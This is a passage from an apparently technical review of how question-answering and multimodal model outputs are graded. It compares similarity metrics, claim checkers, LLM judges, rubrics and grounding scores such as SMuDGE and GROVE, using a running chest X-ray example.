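Word recall agreed with human judgements almost as well as GPT-3.5 did, and far better than the other similarity metrics. It averaged 0.85 for correct answers and 0.23 for wrong ones. Word-overlap F1 averaged 0.45 for correct answers, and half of them scored 0.33 or less, so a pass mark of 0.5 rejected most of the answers that people had accepted. The researchers examined 448 correct answers with an F1 of 0.3 or below. In 61% of cases, the answer contained more than the reference. In another 11%, the question was open-ended and the reference gave only one of many good answers, a problem that recall doesn't solve.

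Recall worked here because the references consisted almost entirely of fact-bearing words. They averaged 2.2 words on Natural Questions and 2.5 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining two documents. References averaged 11 words on the third dataset, TopiOCQA, and the table's correlations combine all three datasets. For the ten-word chest X-ray reference, recall gives 0.90 to candidate A, which is wrong, and 0.30 to candidate B, which is correct. Recall can also be misleading for lists, as in the *SC-Arena* example.

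### How far apart the answers are

The best published results for similarity metrics come from tests in which the good and bad answers are very different. *RAG-Zeval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 50 questions based on Wikipedia pages. ChatGPT had answered each question twice, once with the page and once without, and two people had chosen the answer that was more faithful to the page. ROUGE-L and BERTScore agreed with the human choice 90% of the time, and BLEU 86%. Four methods that used GPT-4o as the judge scored 93% to 96%, counting ties as half.

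An answer written from a page tends to reuse its names, numbers and phrases, while an answer written from memory has less reason to. Counting the words each answer shares with the page is therefore a good way to tell which answer was written with access to it. Detecting a text-only model is a similar task, but the method doesn't carry over to evidence such as an X-ray, which contains no words to reuse. Word overlap also doesn't measure truth, since an answer from memory may be correct.

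Li and colleagues ran the same metrics on a harder task with 280 questions, each with a reference answer and responses from two real systems that retrieve documents. People had judged which response was more correct, and by how much. The metrics' correlations with those judgements were 0.30 for BLEU, 0.35 for BERTScore and 0.40 for ROUGE-L. The methods that used GPT-4o had correlations between 0.38 and 0.50, and ROUGE-L did about as well as two of the three ways of prompting GPT-4o. Both responses came from competent systems answering the same question, and small differences in correctness are hard for any grader to detect.

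*TRUE* found the same contrast between two of its 11 datasets. BEGIN contains chatbot replies that people checked against a Wikipedia passage. PAWS contains near-identical sentence pairs, like the two about flights between New York and Florida. The figures are AUROC scores out of 100.

| Metric | BEGIN | PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| Word-overlap F1 | 86.4 | 51.1 |
| BERTScore precision | 87.9 | 77.5 |
| Entailment model | 82.6 | 86.4 |

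On BEGIN, simple word overlap beat a large entailment model, and BERTScore did better than every other metric. Grounded replies in BEGIN shared many more words with the passage than ungrounded replies did. In PAWS, true and false paraphrases share about the same number of words, so counting shared words is no better than guessing at telling them apart. A text-only model that has learned a benchmark's template produces wrong answers that differ from the reference by a word or two, like the false paraphrases in PAWS.

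Some of the measured disagreement also comes from errors in the human labels. *TRUE* rechecked 80 examples that all three of its best metrics seemed to get wrong and found that 35 were mislabelled, compared with 10 in a random sample of 100.

A narrow spread of quality has a similar effect on correlations. In *Beyond BLEU*, Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on nearly 17,000 French questions and answers about plants. A biodiversity expert rated 100 of the generated answers from 1 to 5 on five qualities. The table shows how each metric correlated with the ratings for three of those qualities.

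| Metric | Accuracy | Completeness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.22 | not significant | 0.26 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| BERTScore | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

All the metrics were nearly uncorrelated with the expert's rating of botanical terminology and weakly correlated with fluency. The expert's fluency ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.35, so fluency predicted accuracy about as well as BERTScore did.

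However, these answers were nearly all accurate. The average accuracy rating was 4.74, so the 100 answers lost only 26 points in total, and at least 74 received full marks if the expert used whole numbers. With so few wrong answers, this is a weak test of whether a metric can separate right answers from wrong ones. Because only one expert rated the answers, we also can't tell how much of the disagreement with the similarity scores is noise in the ratings.

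Nainia and colleagues warn that answers with high scores may contain critical errors, but all three examples they print received full marks for accuracy. Two of them instead show correct answers getting low scores. In one, the model was asked for the colour of the hairs under a plant's leaflets and said that semi-erect, fairly dense white hairs covered the underside. The reference was "The hairs are white", so the model's answer got a BLEU of 1.7 and a ROUGE-L of 22 out of 100.

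Language models get low similarity scores on open questions. *RECOM* (2026) compared the answers of five models with people's replies to 11,528 Reddit posts. Scored against the best-matching reply, the models differed little, with average ROUGE-1 between 0.22 and 0.25. Randomly paired texts scored 0.13 to 0.17, so a model could get more than half of its score without addressing the post. On medical questions, *MORQA* (2025) found that BERTScore agreed better than ROUGE-1 with people's overall ratings of English answers. Depending on the data and the type of correlation, BERTScore's correlations ranged from about 0.2 to 0.6 and ROUGE-1's from 0.04 to 0.46.

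### Comparing the answer with its source

When the evidence is a document, a metric can compare the answer with that document instead of a reference answer. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* proposed such a metric, K-Precision, which is the share of the words in an answer that also occur in the passage the model received. Unlike F1, it doesn't penalize an answer for leaving out the rest of the passage, which is reasonable because a short answer can't cover a whole passage.

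The annotators read 544 answers and marked 85% as fully supported by the passage. K-Precision, the share of an answer's words that appear in the passage, had a rank correlation of 0.50 with their verdicts. The correlation was 0.55 for GPT-4 as a judge and only 0.24 for GPT-3.5. It was −0.10 for F1 between the answer and the passage, and zero for BERTScore's F1. So the choice of denominator mattered more than the sophistication of the metric.

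The paper's abstract says that its word-counting metrics correlate highly with human judgements. That is generous for K-Precision, since the paper later calls its correlation of 0.55 for GPT-4 only moderate. Many unsupported answers stay close to the passage's wording but change a detail. In one example, the passage gave a dragonfly's top speed as 22 to 34 miles per hour and its cruising speed as about 9.9. GPT-3.5 used much the same words but gave the speeds as around 30 and about 10 to 15. The annotators called this answer partially supported, but the changed numbers are only a few words among many that match the passage.

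K-Precision is also a poor measure of whether an answer is right. On Natural Questions, Flan-T5 had a K-Precision of 94% and a word recall of 54% against the reference answers, while GPT-3.5 had a much lower K-Precision (66%) but slightly higher recall (58%). K-Precision was measured with the correct passage and recall with passages from a search, so some of Flan-T5's lower recall may reflect poor search results. But a model can also stick closely to its source and still pick the wrong words from it.

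For images, videos and 3D scenes, K-Precision has nothing to count unless someone first writes a description.

### Ranking systems

BLEU and ROUGE rank translation and summarisation systems better than they grade single texts because errors on individual answers can cancel out in an average. The errors cancel only if the metric makes similar errors for every system, which is not the case when systems answer at different lengths or in different styles.

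*The Illusion of Progress* reports the share of answers that each grader accepted when the prompt included examples:

| Questions | ROUGE-L: Llama | ROUGE-L: Mistral | Judge: Llama | Judge: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 28.1% | 20.9% | 29.2% | 35.8% |
| SQuAD | 22.0% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 22.6% |
| TriviaQA | 63.7% | 53.8% | 69.4% | 69.7% |

Llama scores higher than Mistral on all three datasets under ROUGE-L, but the judge rates Mistral higher on two and the models level on the third. ROUGE-L isn't always stricter than the judge. On SQuAD, it accepted more of Llama's answers than the judge did, so at least 150 of the 4,150 answers passed ROUGE-L although the judge marked them wrong.

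Fine-tuning produces a larger version of the same distortion. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* compared GPT-3.5 with FiD, a small model fine-tuned on each dataset. On Natural Questions, FiD scored 53.9 on word-overlap F1 and GPT-3.5 scored 16.2. On word recall, which agreed better with human judgements, GPT-3.5 led by 58.0 to 54.5, and it also overtook FiD on recall on the other two datasets. FiD led on F1 because it had learned to answer in the few words that the references use.

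In EVOUNA, BERTScore ranked FiD first and Bing Chat last among five systems on Natural Questions. Human judges ranked Bing Chat second, about nine points ahead of FiD. Word matching gave the same top two systems as the human judges, but no automatic grader reproduced the full human ranking on either of the two question sets.

When every system has to express the same facts, the metrics can agree well with human scores even on single texts. *XQDT* (2026) tested them on WebNLG, a task in which systems turn a list of facts into sentences. BLEU's correlation with human scores was 0.78 for single texts and 0.77 for whole systems, and BERTScore's was 0.80 and 0.70. A system that receives the facts can copy the names and dates, so a missing or altered fact probably accounts for more of the difference between two outputs than it does in open question answering.

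### A medical leaderboard

Even a reliable ranking reflects only the text that the metric scored. Medico 2025 was a competition on endoscopy images, which doctors take with a camera inside the gut. Teams answered questions about the images and, in a separate task, explained their answers. Gautam, Thambawita and colleagues (2026) analysed nine of the systems in *Beyond the Leaderboard*. Most were general vision-language models fine-tuned for the task.

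The organisers scored the answers with BLEU and other similarity metrics. On the main test set, CVG-IBA came first with a BLEU of 0.502, and 0.494 was enough to reach the top quarter. On a second test set with 500 new images, CVG-IBA's score fell by 0.048, and MM-SSNCE and Team Nepal tied for first. The average team's score changed by 0.021 between the two sets, more than twice the gap between the leaders, so the ranking of the top teams meant little.

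An LLM judge scored the explanations from 0 to 1 on five qualities, and its ranking partly agreed with the ranking by similarity scores. Team Nepal led on all five qualities, and CVG-IBA, which ranked third on BLEU in the second test set, was near the top. MM-SSNCE, which had concentrated on answering, was not among the four best teams for explanations.

The gap between fluency and faithfulness was much clearer. The fourth-placed team, IReL, scored 0.82 for clarity, the same as CVG-IBA, but only 0.27 for faithfulness and 0.25 for completeness. Explanations about whether a finding was present averaged 0.66 for clarity and 0.06 for faithfulness. In the answering task, the same judge model had marked 93% of the required points correct for questions of that type. The systems therefore usually answered these questions correctly, but the judge rated their explanations as almost entirely unfaithful.

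Gautam and colleagues did not compare BLEU with the judge's verdict on each answer, so we can't tell from the competition how often BLEU misgraded an answer. Clinicians also did not check the judge at scale. But a team could top the BLEU table without BLEU scoring its explanations, which are the part a doctor would read to decide whether to trust the answer.

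## Measures that check facts, and how they fail

A measure of factual correctness has to score candidate B above candidate A, the reverse of what the similarity metrics do. Most measures built for this purpose rank B higher when they work as designed, but very few can detect whether candidate B's writer had looked at the X-ray.

### Counting only the names

Entity-BLEU, which Wu and colleagues designed for protein answers, ignores the stock phrases and applies BLEU only to the biological names, which a program finds using a fixed vocabulary. Ding and colleagues count runs of up to four names and Pan and colleagues count runs of up to two, so their scores are not on the same scale.

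Recognising synonyms matters more than deleting ordinary words. Suppose a vocabulary for chest X-rays contains "small", "pleural effusion", "left" and "right", and each counts as one item. The reference answer then has three items. Candidate A matches two of the three items and one of the two pairs, so it scores √(2/3 × 1/2), or 0.58, compared with 0.78 on ordinary BLEU-4. Candidate B's only listed word is "left", so it has no pairs, and even on single items the brevity penalty cuts its score to e^(1 − 3), or 0.14. B beats A only if the program also recognises "a little fluid has collected around the left lung" as a small left pleural effusion, in which case B scores 1.00.

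The vocabulary also determines which errors count. If it left out the words for sides, candidate A would get a perfect score. "No pleural effusion" would match "pleural effusion" unless the program treated the negation as a separate item. Counting pairs also makes order matter, so an answer that lists the right three protein domains in reverse order has no matching pairs. *ProtTeX* (2025) avoids the order problem by dividing the number of keywords the two answers share by the number that appear in either. Candidate A gets 2/4 on this score and candidate B gets 1/3, so the synonym problem remains.

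Entity-BLEU suits proteins better because databases give domains and functions standard names. Better evidence also raises the score sharply. On one set of protein-function questions, Ding and colleagues raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 8.7 to 35.4 by filtering its database search results for relevance to the question. But the score doesn't depend on where a name came from, so a model that reproduces memorised training answers also scores well.

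### Testing whether one text supports another

An entailment model can grade a candidate answer by estimating whether the reference answer or a source document supports it, contradicts it or does neither.

SummaC was built to check summaries. To handle long texts, it splits the source and the summary into sentences, scores how well each source sentence supports each summary sentence, and keeps the best match for each summary sentence. AlignScore compares each sentence with passages of a few hundred words, so it can find support spread over several neighbouring sentences.

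When the reference answer is the first text, candidate B passes if the model treats a pleural effusion and fluid around the lung as the same thing. Candidate A fails because nothing in the reference supports an effusion on the right. However, A does not strictly contradict the reference, since a patient can have fluid on both sides. A measure that requires support will reject A, while one that only checks for contradictions may accept it.

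The direction of the test matters too. Candidate B passes in both directions, but "There is a pleural effusion" passes in only one. It follows from the reference answer but leaves out the side. To catch the omission, a grader has to test whether the candidate supports the reference.

The entailment model in *TRUE* was much better than BERTScore at detecting when near-identical sentences differ in meaning, the kind of error candidate A makes. However, SummaC was worse than ROUGE-L at separating right from wrong short answers to factual questions. One possible reason is that an answer like "1813" isn't a sentence, so it contains little that another text could support.

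### Checking an answer claim by claim

A sentence can be partly true, so some measures check each claim separately. FActScore, a measure from 2023, has a language model split an answer into short statements that each make one claim. A model then checks each claim against a source such as Wikipedia, and the score is the share of claims the source supports. The faithfulness score in RAGAS, a toolkit for testing systems that retrieve documents, follows the same steps but checks claims against the documents the system retrieved.

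Candidate A makes three claims: there is a pleural effusion, it is small, and it is on the right. A radiologist's report would support the first two, so A scores 0.67. The report would support all three of B's claims, so B scores 1.00 and now correctly ranks above A.

A's score of 0.67 depends on how the model splits the sentence. If the model keeps it whole, the sentence is one false claim and A scores 0. Padding a wrong answer with true statements also raises its score. Seven more true statements about the heart and ribs would raise A to 9/10, because the wrong side counts the same as any other claim, much as it counts the same as any other word in ROUGE-1.

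Martin, Walden and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Through the MIRAGE*, extended claim checking to answers that draw on several sources, including audio and video. Their framework, MiRAGE, is unrelated to the 2026 *Mirage* study of missing images. Its first score, InfoF1, is the F1 of two shares:

InfoP = claims in the answer that the evidence supports ÷ all claims in the answer

InfoR = reference claims that the answer contains ÷ all reference claims

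InfoR penalises omissions. The answer "There is a pleural effusion" has an InfoP of 1 but an InfoR of 1/3, so its InfoF1 is 0.50.

CiteF1, the second score, checks citations:

CiteP = claims that their cited sources support ÷ all claims in the answer

CiteR = reference claims that the answer attributes to a source that supports them ÷ all reference claims

Suppose a patient's lungs were clear on an X-ray in March and showed an effusion in April. An answer reports both facts correctly but cites the April X-ray for each. Its InfoF1 is 1, but only one of the two citations is right, so its CiteF1 is 0.50.

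Older citation measures grade whole sentences, so one unsupported detail can make an otherwise correct sentence fail. Martin and colleagues point out that this rewards unnaturally short sentences with one claim each.

MiRAGE matched human judgements more closely than the older measures did on all three datasets tested. For articles written from videos, InfoP and CiteP were the only automatic scores that consistently tracked people's judgements of grounding. The older measures, adapted to video, had low or negative correlations with those judgements.

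### Errors in the checker

Every claim-based score depends on the model that decides whether a source supports a claim. Martin and colleagues measured how often such models were right. The table gives selected results in per cent, with a dash where they report no result.

| Model | Text | Audio | Video | Audio and video together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 73.3 | – | 79.6 | – |
| CLUE 3B | 63.9 | 89.8 | 74.6 | 70.1 |
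| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 65.3 | 81.9 | 50.5 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 64.0 | – | 22.1 | – |

The best result for video is about 80% accuracy. If a checker with that accuracy is equally likely to misjudge true and false claims, candidate B's expected score falls from 1.00 to 0.80 and candidate A's from 0.67 to 0.60. The gap shrinks from 0.33 to 0.20. The checker would accept all three of B's true claims only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Averaging over many answers removes most of this noise, but the score of a single answer is unreliable.

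Checking claims against a written reference is easier and cheaper than checking them against video, but it penalises true statements that the reference leaves out. *MovieRecapsQA*, by Shaar, Thymes and colleagues, tries a compromise using 60 online videos in which a narrator retells a film's plot over clips from it. GPT-4.1 turned the narration into short facts and wrote 8,231 questions from them. GPT-4.1 mini rates each answer's factuality from 0 to 5, using the answer's claims, the relevant facts and the film's subtitles.

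By this score, the commercial models often became more factual when the researchers removed the video and left the dialogue. Shaar and colleagues take this as a sign that the models understand pictures poorly, which is plausible because every model did worst on the questions that depended on vision. The judge may also have contributed, because it can read the subtitles but never sees the picture. It can therefore confirm a claim from the dialogue more easily than one about a visual detail the narrator didn't mention.

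### A system with no documents

A faithfulness score can be high because an answer agrees with its sources or because there are no sources to disagree with. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) compared five ways of finding documents for 250 biomedical questions and also tested the system with no documents. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and then graded them using the evaluation software DeepEval.

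| System | Faithfulness | Answer relevancy |
|---|---|---|
| Five retrieval methods | 0.893 to 0.902 | 0.658 to 0.701 |
| No documents | 0.978 | 0.287 |

The system without documents had the highest faithfulness, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.965 to 0.990. No retrieval method's interval goes above 0.922, so the gap is too large to be chance.

Bal and Puhan explain that DeepEval's score counts claims that don't contradict the documents, so answers given without documents had nothing to contradict. A measure that counts supported claims, as FActScore does, would have given these answers 0. Candidates A and B would both score 1.00 on DeepEval's measure if nobody supplied a report of the X-ray.

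The instructions may also have played a part, since they required the model to reply that evidence was insufficient if the documents didn't contain the answer. Such a reply makes few claims that could be wrong and doesn't answer the question, which would fit the low relevancy score.

Bal and Puhan conclude that faithfulness is unreliable on its own and should be read alongside relevancy. Reading the two together would have caught this case, but relevancy is also a weak check on facts. "The effusion is on the right" is a relevant answer to a question about which side the effusion is on, even if it is actually on the left. The RAGAS version of answer relevance relies on embeddings. A model generates a question that the answer would fit, and the score is the cosine similarity between that question and the real one.

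### Similarity inside a claim checker

Claim checking can also bring back the weakness it was meant to remove if it judges support by similarity. Sovrano and Bacchelli (2026), in *Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, tested how closely six language models stuck to programming textbooks when answering 90 popular Stack Overflow questions. They called their measure a version of FActScore but replaced its support check. A program split each answer into clauses and counted a clause as supported if the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of some clause in the textbook was above 0.7.

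The reasoning behind the 0.7 cut-off is that a clause has a subject, a predicate and an object, each worth a third, so a score above 0.7 requires all three to match. By that logic, "the effusion is on the right" fails against "the effusion is on the left" because only two parts match. But cosine similarity doesn't count matching parts, and the negated sentence in Cao's polar bear example would easily pass this cut-off.

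Moving the cut-off doesn't solve the problem. Sovrano and Bacchelli report that with a cut-off well below two-thirds, the measure gave 100% to details outside the textbook's scope. At 0.9 and above, it rejected nearly everything because it required identical wording.

Their results also show that such a score is a poor measure of correctness. Without the textbook, the models answered the questions correctly but had a median score of 0%. With passages from the textbook, the medians ranged from 22.2% for GPT-4o to 40% for GPT-3.5-turbo. The 165 participants in a study did not rate the textbook-based answers as significantly more correct than the others.

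Sticking to the retrieved text sometimes led to wrong answers. One question was about the difference between "self" and "yourself" in the programming language Smalltalk. The search missed the textbook's brief mention of "yourself", and the smaller models wrongly answered that "yourself" doesn't exist. The larger models usually avoided this mistake by using information from their training.

### LLM judges

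An LLM judge can detect that candidate B means the same as the reference answer and that "right" contradicts "left". On short factual answers, the best judges agree closely with people. For *VISTAQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images, Nasr Azadani, Wang and colleagues compared automatic graders with human verdicts on 250 answers. GPT-5.4 agreed with people on 93.2% of them. Its agreement corrected for chance was 0.864, compared with 0.840 for the much smaller Qwen2.5-14B. Exact matching agreed on 52.0%, which is 0 after the correction, because it accepted none of the answers people had marked correct.

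As with similarity metrics, even a low error rate can distort a ranking if the errors affect some models more than others, and a judge's errors may also depend on which model wrote the answer.

Judges also become less reliable when a single score covers several qualities. Pan and colleagues' judge rated answers about proteins from 0 to 10 for recall of the reference's entities, precision, specificity and plausibility, and averaged the ratings. Qwen3-8B, given only the protein's sequence, had an Entity-BLEU of 0.00 on questions about which reaction an enzyme speeds up.

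| Quality | Qwen3-8B's average rating |
|---|---|
| Recall | 0.00 |
| Precision | 6.99 |
| Specificity | 9.81 |
| Plausibility | 2.60 |
| Overall | 4.98 |

The model named none of the right entities, but the judge gave it half marks, mainly for being specific. It also scored 33.7 on ROUGE-L, so it got substantial credit on the similarity metric too for an answer in the right form.

### Rubrics

A rubric replaces an overall impression with a list of things to check. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) introduces GAMUT, a benchmark of 1,813 questions about everyday photographs, mostly taken with smart glasses. One question is about identifying a dish, its ingredients and how to prepare it.

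For each question, Gemini 3.1 Pro searched the web and drafted a structured description of a good answer, which people then revised. The description can require every item on a list, any two of seven items, or steps in a certain order. Fixed rules turn it into about 15 yes-or-no checks because judges grade those more consistently than a complicated structure.

For each check, the judge decides whether the answer meets it (M), partly meets it (P), omits it (S) or contradicts it (C). The checks fall into three tiers of importance, and each tier gets a score:

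Tier score = (M + 0.5P − 2C) ÷ (M + P + S + 2C)

The final score weights the critical tier at 0.6, the valuable tier at 0.3 and the background tier at 0.1.

A small rubric for the X-ray could have two critical checks, that there is a pleural effusion and that it is on the left, and one valuable check, that it is small. There are no background checks, so we share out their weight in proportion, which gives the critical checks a weight of 2/3 and the valuable check 1/3. Candidate A meets one critical check and contradicts the other, so its critical score is (1 − 2) ÷ (1 + 2), or −0.33. It meets the valuable check, which brings its total to 0.11.

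| Answer | ROUGE-1 F1 | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate B, correct in its own words | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| "There is a small pleural effusion" | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Candidate A, wrong side | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The rubric reverses the order that ROUGE-1 gives. A text-only model that picks a side at random scores 0.56 on average, less than the 0.67 for leaving the side out, so guessing raises its expected score only if it is right more than 62.5% of the time. Under ROUGE-1, a random guess in the reference's wording averages 0.95 and omitting the side scores 0.75, so the model should always guess. The rubric's penalty for naming the wrong side doesn't help when the answer is easy to guess, though. If 90% of the effusions are on the left, a model that always answers "left" averages 0.91 on the rubric.

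GAMUT mostly measures completeness. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 58.7%, and GPT-4o scored 34.2%. GPT-4o contradicted slightly fewer of the checks (3.4% versus 4.1%) but omitted 54.3% of them, compared with 29.2% for Gemini. GPT-4o's lower score therefore reflects shorter or less thorough answers rather than more false statements.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

Chen and colleagues graded all 14 models with three different judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the models identically, and their scores for each model differed by at most two points. Qwen3-VL 235B was 4 to 11 points more lenient with every model. The researchers conclude that no judge favoured its own answers.

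This holds for Gemini and Claude but is doubtful for Qwen. The Qwen judge's scores averaged 7 points higher than Gemini's, but the gap was 11 points for its own answers, the largest for any model. The second largest, 9.3 points, was for the smaller Qwen3-VL 8B. As a result, Qwen3-VL 235B moved from just below GPT-4o to five points above it.

Self-preference is one possible explanation. Another is that the judge misses contradictions, which would help the two Qwen models most because they contradicted the rubric more often than any others. Either way, the choice of judge changed which of two models came out ahead.

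Agreement between judges also can't reveal a bias in the rubrics. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the questions and rubrics and then ranked first. People checked the drafts, but the rubrics might still favour the facts that Gemini tends to mention, whoever does the grading.

### GAMUT without the photographs

Chen and colleagues also made a text-only version of GAMUT, in which each question names the subject of the photograph. Every model scored higher on it, most by 10 to 20 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 58.7 to 73.7, GPT-4o gained the most (22.3 points) and Claude Opus 4.8 the least (6.8).

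The new wording supplies the fact that the photograph used to supply, so this doesn't test guessing. A model that knows the dish is jollof rice can give the ingredients without seeing the plate. The gain in score estimates how much models lose when they have to identify the subject themselves, and the remaining shortfall reflects gaps in what they know or mention. The text-only version also drops the check on identifying the subject, so the two scores don't cover exactly the same content.

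### Scoring the answer and its place in the evidence

None of these measures asks where in the evidence an answer came from. Nourbakhsh, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *Where is this coming from?*, added location to the grading of questions about scanned documents. Benchmarks of this kind usually score answers by edit distance, the number of characters that a program must change to turn one text into another. Their alternative, SMuDGE, has two parts:

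1. **Match.** Numbers must match exactly, apart from changes of scale such as thousands, and text can match approximately. A wrong number in a mixed answer brings the match score to 0.
2. **Location.** A program searches the page for the words of the answer and measures how far they are from the reference answer. The score is 1 at the same place and falls quickly with distance. It is 0 if the program can't find the answer on the page.

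The main version weights match at 0.25 and location at 0.75. The table shows two of the paper's questions, with two answers to each.

| Reference answer | Candidate answer | Edit-distance score | SMuDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 26, not on the page | 0.50 | 0 |
| 12 | 8.5, from another row of the same table | 0 | 0.01 |
| up to 12 milligrams | up to 12 mgs | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| up to 12 milligrams | up to 1z milligrams | 0.95 | 0.75 |

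SMuDGE ranks the last two answers correctly, but it still gives 0.75 to one with a misread number because the words are in the right place. It can also be too strict. It gave 0 to "2. 72" when the reference was "2.72" because of the extra space.

Three researchers tested the measure by looking at pairs of answers that SMuDGE and edit distance ranked differently. On the 180 pairs where at least two of the researchers agreed, they sided with SMuDGE more often than not on each of the three benchmarks. This is good evidence that SMuDGE improves on edit distance, but not that it tracks correctness in general, because the test left out pairs that both measures ranked the same way.

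SMuDGE also doesn't detect lucky guesses, because the program finds the answer's location and the model never has to point to it. A text-only model that guesses "12" gets full marks for location if "12" is in the right place on the page. The method works only when the answer is a single piece of text in the document, so it can't be used on X-rays.

### Making the model point

*VISTAQA* requires the model to answer each of 1,157 questions and mark the pixels that support its answer. An LLM judge scores the answer 0 or 1. A program scores the marked area from 0 to 1 by its overlap with an area that people have checked. The combined score, GROVE, is the square root of the product of these two scores, with any score below 0.1 first raised to 0.1.

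Suppose a model marks the effusion with an overlap of 0.7. It scores √(1 × 0.7), or 0.84, with candidate B's answer and √(0.1 × 0.7), or 0.26, with candidate A's. A text-only model that guesses the left side correctly but marks an irrelevant area scores √(1 × 0.1), or 0.32. Unlike the other measures, GROVE therefore distinguishes a lucky guess from an answer with the right evidence.

A model can sometimes guess the location too. Fluid around the lung usually collects at the bottom of the chest when a patient is upright, so a model could mark that area without using the image. A correct mark also doesn't prove that the model used that part of the image to reach its answer. In the best-scoring systems, a language model answers the question and writes a prompt for a separate program, SAM3, which draws the area. SAM3 will cause some of the poor marks, and some good marks may have little to do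 with how the language model reached its answer.

The results show why the two scores have to be combined for each answer. Gemini 3 with SAM3 had the highest answer accuracy (62.3%) but the lowest GROVE of the five systems that used SAM3 (39.6 out of 100). GPT-5.4 in reasoning mode was slightly less accurate (61.0%) but had the highest GROVE (45.5).

GROVE also has a loophole. In 314 of the questions, the thing asked about isn't in the image, and the correct response is to point this out and mark nothing. A text-only model could give that response to every question. If the judge accepted it on those 314, the model would score 1 on them and 0.1 on the other 843, for a GROVE of 34.4. All nine specialised models that Nasr Azadani and colleagues tested scored lower, the best reaching 29.0. The paper also reports the two groups of questions separately, which would show that most of the text-only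 model's score came from the 314.

### The measures compared

The table describes how each measure behaves when it works as intended. Swapping the evidence and checking whether the answer changes is a more direct test for lucky guesses than any of these measures.

| Measure | Needs a reference answer? | Needs the evidence? | Does one wrong word clearly lower the score? | Does a reworded correct answer score well? | Does it expose a lucky guess? |
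|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only (Entity-BLEU) | Yes | No | Yes, if the vocabulary includes the word | Only if the program knows the synonyms | No |
| Entailment model (SummaC, AlignScore) | Yes, or a source document | Only if the source document is the evidence | Usually | Usually | No |
| Claim checking (FActScore, RAGAS, MiRAGE) | Only for some versions | Yes, unless a reference stands in for it | Yes, but other true claims dilute the error | Yes | No |
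| LLM judge with a reference or rubric (GAMUT) | Yes, or a rubric | No | Usually, and a rubric can add a penalty | Yes | No, though a penalty makes risky guesses costly |
| Answer and its place on the page (SMuDGE) | Yes | Yes, as readable text | Yes for numbers, but the right place still earns credit | Partly | No |
| Answer and marked pixels (GROVE) | Yes, with a marked area | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often, unless the place is guessable too |
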